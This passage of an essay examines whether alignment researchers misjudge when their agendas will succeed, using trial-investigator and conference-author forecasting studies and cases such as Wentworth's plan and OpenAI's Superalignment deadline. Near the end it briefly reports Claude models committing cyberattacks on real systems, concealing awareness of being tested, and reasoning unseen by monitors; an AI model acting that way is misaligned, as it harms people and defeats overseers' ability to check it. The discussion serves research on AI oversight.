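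She has added five years to her honest estimate because the consensus is more pessimistic than she is. A researcher who is more pessimistic than the consensus would shorten his estimate instead. If his private evidence pointed to 50 years, his honest forecast would be 40, but he would say 35. Concern for reputation therefore pulls forecasts toward what the audience already believes, and produces pessimism signaling only in people who are more optimistic than their audience.

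The researcher also has to guess what her colleagues believe, and she may guess wrong. Five of the six people who posted predictions of the 2021 survey's median answer to the question about too little safety research expected less pessimism than the survey found. Someone who shaded her estimate toward one of those five guesses would have sounded more hopeful than the group she was trying to match.

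This shading can't last once the audience expects it. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) explain in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* that the forecaster can then credibly convey only the direction of her evidence, not its strength. A funder would learn that she expects success sooner than most people do, but not how much sooner.

Competition can push forecasts the other way. If most of the credit goes to the most accurate forecaster, an unusual prediction is attractive because few others will share the credit if it comes true. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters in such a contest give their private evidence too much weight. A researcher with discouraging evidence would then predict a later date than she expects.

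Data on economic forecasters fit this competitive pattern better. *Biased surveys* estimates that forecasters' honest beliefs are 30% to 100% less spread out than the forecasts they publish, so forecasters seem to exaggerate their differences instead of hiding them. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of the reputation model by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. That is mildly reassuring about alignment agendas, since their outcomes are very uncertain.

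The comparison is loose, however, because economic forecasters and laboratory subjects soon learn whether they were right. A researcher who predicts success in 20 years may have retired by then. Marinovic and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Prendergast and Stole in which the audience never checks the outcome and people know how good their own information is. In that model, people exaggerate because an extreme position suggests that they have strong evidence. Researchers who did the same would overstate their optimism or pessimism.

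Marinovic and colleagues also consider an audience that prefers forecasts to lean in one direction. The forecaster leans further that way when the reward is larger, and less when public information is more precise. There is little public information about how long an alignment agenda should take, so the audience's preferences could have a large effect. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that more optimistic stock analysts have had more successful careers, even after allowing for accuracy. An audience that preferred pessimism would presumably encourage pessimistic forecasts, but nobody has shown that alignment researchers face such an audience.

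### Reasons to take pessimists at their word

Pessimists often give reasons as well as a number. In the 2021 survey, people who gave high probabilities of disaster tended to leave more substantive comments. Someone who only wanted to sound serious could have given just the number. Long arguments don't prove sincerity, since people can also argue at length to impress, but other researchers can check an argument whatever its author's motives. Some pessimists keep their arguments secret for safety reasons, so a brief answer doesn't prove that someone is posturing.

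Pessimism can also hurt a leader, since saying that an agenda will probably fail may lose them grants and recruits, as the earlier model of fundraising implied. People usually don't accept such losses for a claim they don't believe. But a willingness to accept them also makes a statement a convincing sign of loyalty or seriousness. Losses are therefore better evidence against signaling when the researcher loses money or work and gains no standing with colleagues.

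The pessimists may also be right. A researcher who gives an agenda a 5% chance of success deserves no suspicion if the evidence supports that estimate. Even in a community that rewards pessimism, many members may have become pessimistic for good reasons and would give the same estimates without the rewards.

Some pessimism is motivated belief. Herd, for example, describes people who like to see themselves as willing to face bad news. They aren't signaling, because they would give the same estimates in private, but their estimates may be just as wrong as those of people who are.

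Not everyone with high standing in the field sounds gloomy. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. It also reports that fewer people now think alignment must succeed on the first try, although Eliezer Yudkowsky and others still fear there won't be time for repeated attempts. Leike works for a company that sells AI, so incentives favor his optimism too. But if respected researchers can be hopeful in public, others have less need to pretend to be gloomy.

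### What would show that signaling occurs

The direct evidence of pessimism signaling in alignment is very thin, mostly anecdotes about status and analogies with book reviewers and economists. No published study appears to have compared what researchers say about their own agendas in public with what they say in private. If signaling is common, we would expect researchers to be more hopeful in private than in public, or to change their answers to suit the audience.

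A participant in the 2020 survey described talking to people who might be put off by high probabilities of AI soon transforming the world. After two such conversations, the participant noticed having unintentionally given lower figures than usual. The participant had also felt uneasy about reporting a 65% risk in the survey when respected colleagues would probably say 10%. These answers were about AI in general, not a research agenda, but they show someone feeling pressure to sound less alarmed.

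The organizer of the 2021 survey suggested that calling a risk unlikely but worth attention makes someone sound like a careful scientist, while calling it likely makes them sound like a prophet of doom. If many researchers feel pressure to avoid sounding alarmist, their public statements should be less pessimistic than their anonymous answers. One reader compared the 2021 results with about 15 earlier estimates, many of them public, and found that only three were more pessimistic than the survey. But three earlier anonymous surveys had also found less pessimism, so anonymity can't be the whole explanation.

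Comparing anonymous and named answers may not settle the question even with better data. Marinovic and colleagues report that economic forecasters often seem to give anonymous surveys the figures they have already prepared for publication. Changing the figures takes effort, and forecasters may worry that the survey's editor will notice the difference. An alignment researcher who has long told colleagues "30 years" might write 30 on an anonymous form for the same reasons, even if she privately believes 15.

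## How far researchers misjudge their own projects

Most evidence on how far researchers misjudge their own projects comes from fields where projects finish and somebody records the result. Clinical trials are a good source because a public registry lists each trial's main question, recruitment target and planned end date before the first patient joins.

### Principal investigators and their own trials

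For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the principal investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials between 2013 and 2017 to ask for forecasts about their own trials. The 740 who replied (16.7%) each gave the probability that their trial's main result would be statistically significant in favor of the treatment, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would close by the date first registered. By June 2019, enough trials had finished or passed their closing dates to score many of the forecasts.

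| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Brier score from using the base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| On-time completion | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three events. Their average forecast was 16 percentage points too high for the result and 59 points too high for the date. They scored no better on results than someone who always answered 50%, who would score 0.25 (lower is better). They did much worse on recruitment and dates. Someone who assumed that every trial would finish late would have scored 0.13 on dates.

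The base rate for a positive result, 48.3%, came from earlier figures on how often experimental drugs advance from one phase of testing to the next. The other two base rates came from thousands of trials in the same registry, 27.3% of which had finished on time. Even that figure may be too high, because it left out trials that were still running, many of which were presumably late.

Confident investigators made the worst forecasts about recruitment and dates. More than half of all investigators put the chance of full recruitment at 90% or higher. The few who were extremely pessimistic about recruitment or timing made better forecasts than those who gave moderate answers. Some investigators were also too confident that their trials would produce positive results. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit its designers expect, its leader should rarely put the chance of a positive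 result above 80%, but 22% of investigators put it at 90% or higher.

### Whether they could tell good trials from bad

A forecaster can be far too optimistic and still know which projects are most promising. The last column of the table measures this ability to rank projects, using the AUC ("area under the curve"). If one trial with a positive result and one without are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the first trial's investigator gave the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

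AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If every investigator had given a forecast 20 points lower, the Brier scores would have changed but the AUC would not. A funder can correct a uniform exaggeration by subtracting the same amount from every forecast, but this doesn't fix forecasts that are in the wrong order.

The investigators' forecasts of their results contained useful information (the AUC was 0.76), but their forecasts of on-time completion contained almost none. Projects that investigators thought were more likely than not to finish on time did so 14% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the sample as a whole.

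The Brier scores support the same conclusion. If every investigator had given the group's average forecast, their score on results would have been 0.27, worse than the actual 0.25, so the differences between their forecasts helped. Their score on dates would have been 0.46, better than the actual 0.52, even though the average forecast was overoptimistic.

The investigators forecast whether a trial would meet its own planned date, so a ten-year trial with a generous schedule could count as on time and a two-year trial with a tight one as late. The study didn't test whether investigators can tell a long trial from a short one, although a funder comparing agendas mostly wants to know which will take longer.

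### What the trial study leaves open

Part of the contrast between results and dates comes from how Benjamin and colleagues scored them. A trial that closed one day late counted as late, and one that recruited 99 of its 100 patients counted as having failed to recruit. The three rows also cover different trials, and the 104 with known results were more often large and late-stage. When Benjamin and colleagues scored recruitment and dates for these 104 alone, the forecasts were somewhat more accurate.

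The low response rate is another concern. Those who replied resembled a sample of 100 non-respondents in most of the characteristics that Benjamin and colleagues recorded, but nobody knows how optimistic the non-respondents were.

The study also doesn't show why the investigators were optimistic. They may have believed their forecasts or wanted to project confidence. They may not have thought very hard, since nobody paid them for accuracy and nearly all their answers were multiples of five. Some may have said 50% for the main result because researchers are supposed to be uncertain when they start a trial, which would make the group look better calibrated than it was.

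Only the investigators forecast these trials. If outsiders had also given on-time completion a 72% chance, they would have made the same error, and neither self-selection nor incentives would be needed to explain it. An earlier study of neurologists found no sign that investigators were more optimistic about a treatment than independent experts.

Other people who work on trials don't necessarily forecast dates well either. In *Clinical research nurse predictions of trial failure, recruitment and retention*, research nurses correctly predicted in 16 of 23 cases whether recruitment would be on time. Recruitment was late in 18 of the 23, so they would have done slightly better by always predicting a delay.

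Trial protocols provide evidence of optimism that doesn't depend on who answers a survey. Before a trial starts, its designers state how large a benefit they expect, because this determines how many patients they need. *Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials*, by Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues, compares the expected benefits with the results of large American cancer trials published from 2007 to 2017. It uses the hazard ratio, which compares how fast patients die or relapse with and without the new treatment and is below 1 when the treatment helps. The observed ratio was typically 1.26 times the expected one, so a treatment that designers expected to cut the death rate by 30% would have cut it by about 12%.

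Trial designers may not have believed their own figures, though. Benjamin and colleagues point out that researchers who know they can't recruit many patients may assume a large benefit to justify a small trial.

### Authors and their own papers

AI researchers make a similar error about their own papers. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, to estimate the probability that each paper would be accepted. The question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, about 21%.

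The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. Seeing the base rate didn't make the authors use it. More than 5% of the answers were 100%.

In Rastogi and colleagues' survey, papers that authors gave up to a 35% chance of acceptance were accepted about as often as predicted. Above 35%, the forecast had no relation to the outcome, so a paper with a forecast of 90% was no more likely to be accepted than one with a forecast of 40%. Fewer than 15% of the forecasts were below 40%, so most of them had little predictive value.

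More experienced authors predicted only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance. Authors the conference had invited to oversee its reviewers averaged a Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for those invited to review. Anyone who answered 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19, which is better than either group.

Rastogi and colleagues received only about 27% of the possible answers. Papers that the conference later accepted accounted for 27% of those answers, so strong papers did not dominate the sample. The team promised that reviewers and co-authors wouldn't see the answers, but authors who doubted this may still have exaggerated.

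Peer review depends partly on luck. When two independent committees judged the same NeurIPS papers in 2021, they disagreed on 23% of them. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained AI models to predict acceptance from a paper's contents alone. Their best model was right 68% of the time on papers from another leading conference, in a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. They roughly estimate that even an ideal predictor would reach only about 80%. Luck helps explain why authors can't predict decisions well, but when decisions are hard to predict, forecasts should stay close to the base rate, and a forecast of 70% is far above it.

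Authors are better at ranking their own papers against each other. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) had 1,342 researchers rank their own submissions to another conference, ICML, in 2023 and counted citations over the following 16 months. The papers that authors ranked first received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked last. These rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

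So a funder might learn more by asking researchers to rank several projects than by asking when each will succeed. But these authors were ranking finished papers, and a new agenda is closer to an untested idea. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked specialists in language processing which idea in each of 45 pairs would perform better in experiments. The specialists worked in groups of five and were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The pairs were deliberately difficult and the ideas were other people's, so researchers might do better at ranking their own projects.

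### The planning fallacy

People also underestimate how long ordinary tasks will take them. In the planning fallacy, people are confident that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five experiments on it with university students.

In the first study, students close to finishing an undergraduate thesis predicted when they would submit it. On average they expected to need 33.9 more days but took 55.5, excluding four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished even by then.

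Still, students who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. These students had nearly finished, whereas the trial investigators hadn't yet recruited anyone when they registered their trials. Perhaps people can judge which projects will take longest only once they have done most of the work.

In the second experiment, students were on average 74% certain that they would finish a piece of academic work by the date they gave, but only 37% did. Students who knew that the experimenters would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest, which makes it less likely that the students were only trying to impress someone.

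When students in the third experiment thought aloud while predicting when they would finish, 71% of their remarks were about how they would do the work. Only 3% were about problems that might arise, and 1% about past problems. They also blamed one-off causes for their own past delays more often than for a friend's, which gave them less reason to expect another delay.

In their last two experiments, Buehler and colleagues gave students a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Some students first recalled when they had finished similar work. Others did the same and also described how this assignment could follow that pattern. Separate observers then predicted when the students who had received no prompt would finish. The observers saw each student's own prediction, along with the student's plans, past record or both.

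| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Students who also linked it to this assignment | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Observers of the students with no prompt | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Recalling the past did not change students' predictions unless they connected it to the task in front of them. Making that connection removed their optimism but did not make their predictions more accurate, because the predictions were now as likely to be too late as too early. The observers predicted dates that were too late. Their average error was larger than the students', but the difference was not statistically significant.

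Relying entirely on past experience would also have misled the students. They remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment several days early. A base rate helps only if the new project resembles the old ones and people remember the old ones correctly.

### Three alignment researchers and a puzzle

The organizer of a planning workshop saw alignment researchers make a similar error. He gave three young researchers, one at a time, a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn its rules by moving things around, but these three had to write out a complete solution before making a move and say how likely each step was to work.

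Each of the three researchers decided the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they found another doubtful assumption and again gave it about 70%, though one researcher lowered his estimate to 60% after a failure. Each made three attempts, and all nine assumptions were wrong. Together, the nine forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.48, close to the trial investigators' score on dates.

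A later group that included more experienced people did better. One member solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success.

This is an anecdote about three people, told by someone who already thought that researchers were too confident in their plans. Puzzles also contain deliberate traps, unlike problems in nature. But the exercise does show a specific error that could affect a research agenda. If an approach can work only when some assumption is true, the assumption is important but no more likely to be true. A researcher who has already committed to the approach may find it hard to separate the assumption's importance from its likelihood.

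### Whether the optimism does harm

Some researchers and economists argue that such optimism is harmless or even useful. In *The research optimist's defense* (2016), Benjamin and Kimmelman, who both later worked on the trial study, consider five arguments for tolerating it in clinical research. They conclude that each has some merit, but none removes the moral concern about a whole community of overoptimistic researchers.

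Optimism can be measured objectively across 536 forecasts with known outcomes, but not from a single forecast, since a trial with a 90% chance of success may still fail. The argument that nobody can measure it objectively is much stronger for alignment, where so few agendas have finished.

Another possible explanation is that researchers aren't used to thinking in probabilities, so their numbers may not mean what they seem to. The trial investigators did round heavily, but rounding can't explain the difference between 13% and 72%.

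The designers of the cancer trials expected too much even though the trials had gone through review, which others trust to catch such exaggeration. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* also found that overestimates of a treatment's benefit were common in protocols submitted to these committees. The overestimates were small in trials with industry sponsors and larger in trials started by investigators. Investigators who based their expectations on pilot data overestimated little or not at all, while those who relied on expert opinion overestimated substantially. Industry trials may also be more likely to have pilot data, so these differences may overlap.

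Optimism has varied with circumstances, which suggests that it can be reduced. Zakeri and colleagues found that cancer trials from 1955 to 2006 fell short of their expected benefits by more than recent trials did. Brunnermeier and colleagues report that paying participants for accuracy removed the optimism in the anagram experiment discussed earlier.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that optimism does good. He studied 11 development projects in the 1960s and concluded that planners often start worthwhile projects only because they underestimate the difficulties. Once committed, they discover that they are more inventive than they expected, and the project succeeds anyway. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand.

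Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, used 2,062 large infrastructure projects in 104 countries to test Hirschman's idea, which implies that unexpectedly high costs usually come with even larger unexpected benefits. They found that this was rare, and that planners more often underestimated costs and overestimated benefits. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, accepts that Hirschman's pattern sometimes occurs but reports that 80% of projects don't show it.

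Findings about roads and dams may be a poor guide to research, where one great success can make up for many failures. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also measured benefits by a project's first year of operation, and found that projects that disappointed in that year usually continued to disappoint. But a scientific idea can go unused for decades before it proves valuable.

A better defense for research concerns the community as a whole. If all scientists worked on whichever theory looked best, they might abandon a good theory after a few unlucky results. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) describes a model by Zollman in which a community can benefit from members with strong prior beliefs, who keep exploring a theory even when it looks unpromising. Alignment has many agendas and little evidence about which will work, so it may need some researchers like these.

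But that reason for researchers to be optimistic doesn't give funders a reason to believe them. A funder can support a stubborn researcher while privately giving the agenda a 10% chance of success. The harm comes when people plan around the researcher's date, for example by cutting support for a slower alternative because they expect the first agenda to succeed in time.

### What carries over to an alignment agenda

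Researchers forecasting their own agendas probably err in the same direction. Trial investigators, conference authors and students all expected their own work to go better or faster than it did, and the first two groups were experts with clear questions and plenty of precedents. The size of the error is much less likely to carry over. The theses took about 1.6 times as long as predicted, but nothing suggests that an agenda's predicted duration should be multiplied by 1.6. In the computer assignment, students' average error was 1.1 days with a one-week deadline and 2.7 days with a two-week deadline, and a twenty-year forecast is far outside the range of these experiments.

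Deadlines also limited the students' errors. In the second experiment, students with an external deadline expected to finish in about 6 days. They took 11, just ahead of a deadline that was about 13 days away on average. The theses had no such deadline and took three weeks longer than predicted. Usually nothing forces an alignment agenda to finish, so its delays could be much longer. Advanced AI may arrive before the work is done, but that won't make the work finish sooner.

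Optimism is harder to detect in a research agenda than in a clinical trial because an agenda has no clear endpoint. A trial's leader can't easily hide that the trial closed late or recruited too few patients, because the registry still shows the original plan. An agenda's leader can decide that a partial result was the real goal, or that the agenda has grown into a more ambitious one with a later date. Both decisions can be honest, but the original forecast is never scored, and the researchers never learn how far off they were. Most alignment researchers have never seen an agenda through to the end, and even students who had finished dozens of assignments misjudged the next one.

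The usual remedy is to compare a project with similar past ones, but *Backward planning* notes that this works best in the relatively rare cases where comparable projects are easy to identify. A funder could still break an agenda into parts that have precedents, such as building a tool, running a set of experiments or getting another team to repeat a result. Within a year or two, the funder could check the forecasts for those parts and see how much the team tends to underestimate how long its work takes. Those checks wouldn't show whether the approach can succeed, which may be the larger uncertainty for a twenty-year agenda.

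## Dated estimates by alignment researchers and what became of them

A few alignment researchers have publicly given dates for the success of their own agendas, and enough time has passed to check some of those dates. Some were forecasts and others were goals. A goal doesn't necessarily show what someone expects to happen, because it can be sensible to set a goal that one will probably miss.

Suppose a research leader sets three independent goals and privately gives each a 30% chance. Even if those estimates are accurate, the leader will miss all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). A missed goal is weak evidence of bias unless the leader also said how likely it was. Funders can easily mistake a goal for a forecast, because "we aim to solve this in four years" sounds much like "this will take four years".

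### John Wentworth's plan

John Wentworth, who studies the mathematics of agents and concepts, has left the most detailed record. His agenda centers on natural abstractions, which are concepts that very different minds would all arrive at because the concepts suit the structure of the world. In one of his examples, collisions between gas molecules quickly wipe out almost all information about the gas's earlier state, so anyone predicting its future, human or machine, ends up relying on its energy, volume and number of molecules. If AI systems share enough concepts with people, researchers might be able to find a suitable one, such as human values, inside a neural network and make the AI pursue it.

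In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth gave his approach better than a 50% chance of working before AGI arrived, which he expected in 10 to 15 years at the median. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he disclosed that he had held a private gut estimate of 8 years, about 3 to settle the core concepts and 5 to make the theory work in practice. He had allowed for the planning fallacy and unpleasant surprises in the public odds.

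That allowance was modest. Even if the plan were certain to work eventually, its chance of finishing before AGI would fall to about 50% once it needed about as long as AGI did. The 8 years could therefore grow to somewhere between 10 and 15 before "better than 50%" became too high. If the plan had overrun by the same proportion as the student theses, it would have taken about 13 years.

Wentworth also made nearer-term forecasts, which are easier to check.

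| What Wentworth expected | When he expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions, ready to demonstrate | First half of 2022 | He reported that this basically didn't happen |
| The core concepts settled | About the end of 2024 | At the end of 2025 he was looking for the next major piece of the theory |
| Alignment researchers converging on decoding the internal language of neural networks (40% chance, stated in 2022) | Between late 2023 and late 2024 | They did not converge |
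| A general roadmap and set of tools for the whole field | About December 2026 | The field has neither |
| The plan working before AGI (better than 50%) | Before AGI | Still open, but he lowered the odds below 50% in 2024 |

The 40% forecast did little harm to his record, since its Brier score of 0.16 is better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%. The other estimates came without probabilities, so they can't be scored this way, but every one whose date has passed was too early.

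In 2022, despite missing the algorithms milestone, Wentworth judged that progress was in line with his 8-year estimate or slightly ahead of it. Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice a little slower. He noted that this pattern can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, but thought the difference was too small to worry about yet. He had also worked less than planned on both because he accepted almost every conference and workshop invitation and spent time training newcomers. These interruptions reasonably explain one missed milestone, but a planner should expect some every year. The students who underestimated how long their assignments would take also blamed past delays on one-off causes.

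The definition of success changed too. In 2021, the plan was to build an AI that correctly learned human values and pursued them. In 2022, Wentworth decided that researchers would first have to find out which targets an AI could naturally represent, and that willingness to accept correction might be one. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he described looking through an AI's concepts for a good target, and gave no new odds or date for the plan. Each change had a technical reason, and he said the 2022 change hadn't affected his daily work. But more outcomes would now count as success, which makes the 2021 forecast harder to score.

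At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared approach, and so had lowered his odds of a good outcome. He and his collaborator David Lorell thought they needed to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. If "on track" meant finishing in ten years, they would have needed thirty to forty years at their existing pace.

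His next update, *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), gave no odds or date. He called the search for the next foothold "wide open". One commenter objected that his progress did not match how close he had said he was, and that he was trying to leap from a few examples to a general theory.

Wentworth's forecast of a shared roadmap looks wrong. The Shallow Review counts about 70 agendas, and two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from the kind of fundamental understanding he had in mind. Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving problems directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change in 2026. This practical approach isn't the paradigm Wentworth predicted, though it could be called one.

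A more generous judge might point to natural language autoencoders, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One AI model translates the numbers inside another into a written description, and a third model tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a sense this decodes a network's internal language, but Wentworth had written in 2022 that translating a network's contents into plain language was nearly useless without some mathematical structure attached.

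He had also hedged in 2021, saying he might have a workable paradigm that others did not adopt. His account at the end of 2025 suggests he didn't yet have such a paradigm.

Self-selection could explain much of his early optimism. He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been asking slightly the wrong questions, and he saw only about a 10% chance that ordinary training and fixing problems as they appeared would be enough. He was pessimistic about rival approaches but hopeful about his own, which is the pattern that the two filters in the section on pessimism would produce. Motivated belief may have contributed too, since he judged his progress largely by gut feeling and did not expect others to find his routes to success plausible yet.

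There is less sign of strategic reporting. He published the missed milestone, lowered his odds in public and called one of his own projects a major mistake. Someone trying mainly to impress funders would have had good reason to leave these out.

Some of the error also had little to do with his own work. A forecast about the whole field depends on whether other researchers change direction. His odds of finishing before AGI would fall if AI advanced faster, even if the research stayed on schedule. He attributed the drop in 2024 mainly to the field's failure to converge.

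### OpenAI's four-year deadline

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by mid-2027. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort, which included a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It was optimistic but said that success was not guaranteed, and it gave no probability. To count as a success, the solution had to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities.

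Leike explained the four-year deadline in an interview with Daniel Filan, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He wanted a target that was ambitious but felt achievable, and that would still produce something useful if AI advanced very quickly. The deadline was therefore based partly on a guess about when the world might need a solution, which is weak evidence of how long it takes to find one.

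The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then have it work out how to align superintelligence. Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could make such a system trustworthy, and to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026. The final year would go to aligning superintelligence. He made the schedule conditional on AI becoming capable enough, since his team had found GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, too weak to help much with alignment research. If AI progress slowed, the project would take longer but would also be less urgent.

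In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team before this schedule could be tested. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

The dissolution is evidence about OpenAI's support for the work, but provides almost none about whether four years was enough. A funder still has to allow for the risk that support will end. If an agenda has a 60% chance of success with steady support, a 50% chance of keeping that support and no chance without it, its overall chance is 30%. An insider asked how long the research will take may assume steady support without saying so.

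Researchers elsewhere have made progress on automating alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to search the literature, propose training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery, and test the methods on another model. The AI's best methods significantly reduced all ten and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve the AI's results.

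Anthropic published these results in August 2026, within weeks of Leike's target date for mostly finishing an automated researcher. So the target was more realistic than the team's early end might suggest. But the study covered only failures that public benchmarks can already measure, while Leike had hoped to automate at least 99% of the work, including decisions about what to study next. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is still extremely difficult.

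The 2027 deadline hasn't passed, but OpenAI's own test of success is demanding. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. To meet the goal, someone would have to persuade researchers like him by mid-2027. Leike had promised to tell the public if the team missed its goal, but the team no longer exists.

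Recruitment is the most obvious source of bias in this case. The same announcement invited machine learning experts to apply, called the problem tractable and said they could make enormous contributions. This kind of pitch is the most likely to attract ambitious candidates, and a four-year deadline adds urgency without seeming hopeless. Leike may have been sincere, since he told Filan he had become much more optimistic over the previous two years.

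He also said it was easy for people to convince themselves of things they had an incentive to believe, and that outsiders should therefore check whether OpenAI's systems were aligned. He was talking about judgments of finished systems, but outsiders could check a team's forecasts for the same reason.

### Anthropic's interpretability goal for 2027

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 (quoted in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work). He also wrote, in something closer to a forecast, that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years. The two statements don't describe exactly the same achievement, but a planner who remembered only the 2027 goal would think Amodei expected success at least three years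 earlier than he did. Longterm Wiki's own estimate is that interpretability will be ready for safety-critical use in three to seven years.

The goal also fails the clairvoyant test from the first section. "By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and nobody knows how many problems a model has. If auditors plant 20 problems in a test model and find 18, they have detected 90% of the planted problems but may have missed most of the ones that arose by accident.

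Anthropic has made progress toward the goal. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used natural language autoencoders to help find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked findings from this audit using independent methods. In a separate test on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the autoencoders were better at investigating what was wrong than agents without them. These results show that interpretability can detect some important problems, but reliably detecting most of them is much harder than beating other methods on a benchmark.

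Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term agenda of fully understanding how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now focuses more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words, and tracing the causes of bad behavior.

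The team has moved away from the goal of full understanding, but its new priorities fit the 2027 goal well, since they are mostly about detecting and explaining problems. The change is therefore not proof that the 2027 goal has failed.

Lindsey's reasons for the change have little to do with earlier overoptimism. Claude models had misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and Anthropic needed to find out why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than its predecessors, so people who read only a model's written reasoning may miss more. Faster AI progress has made interpretability more necessary, but it has probably also made the 2027 goal harder, because a tool that could find most problems in a 2025 model might miss many in a 2027 one.

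Incentives could still have influenced the original date. An AI company's chief executive benefits if people believe that a way to inspect its models will arrive in time, because this makes continued development look safer. An ambitious date may also help attract researchers and internal funding. But those resources could make early success more likely, so an early goal can be useful even if its author doubts that the team will meet it. Amodei's longer range of five to ten years suggests that he distinguished his goal from his forecast.

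### Why these cases are a selected sample

These three cases are a poor basis for estimating how far off alignment researchers' dates usually are, because few researchers publish dates and even fewer revisit them annually. One reader of Wentworth's 2022 update called annual reflections by someone working full-time on an approach "sorely lacking". Wentworth's errors are easy to list because he kept reporting them. If another researcher made a worse forecast in a private grant proposal, outsiders couldn't check it.

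The shortest estimates can also be checked first. Suppose that a large group of researchers estimate how long agendas will take, that every agenda needs 20 years, and that the estimates average 20 with a standard deviation of 6. After ten years, only about 5% of the estimated dates will have passed. Those estimates will average 7.5 years, and all of them will be wrong. Someone who looked only at these would conclude that alignment researchers are far too optimistic, even though the group's average was right. The alignment field is young enough for this to matter, because a researcher who said "30 years" in 2021 can't be shown to be too optimistic until 2051.

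Publicity also affects which estimates people remember. OpenAI's deadline is memorable partly because the team collapsed, and Amodei's because he runs a large company. A small team that predicted a useful tool within two years and delivered it would probably get less attention.

Successful work can also drop out of an agenda's record when other teams take it over. Leike told Filan that OpenAI's alignment team used to have a practical half, which worked on aligning the company's most capable models. After ChatGPT became a major product, that work spread to other teams and probably came to involve more than a hundred people. The new Superalignment team took over the other half, which worked on problems researchers did not yet have. Judging OpenAI's alignment research by that team alone would leave out the work that had already become useful.

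## Whether skeptics and outsiders correct the estimate

Researchers tend to join agendas they overrate, so a funder may want to ask people who never worked on an agenda when it will succeed. This assumes that insiders give dates that are too early, that outsiders don't make the same error, and that outsiders know enough to give useful answers.

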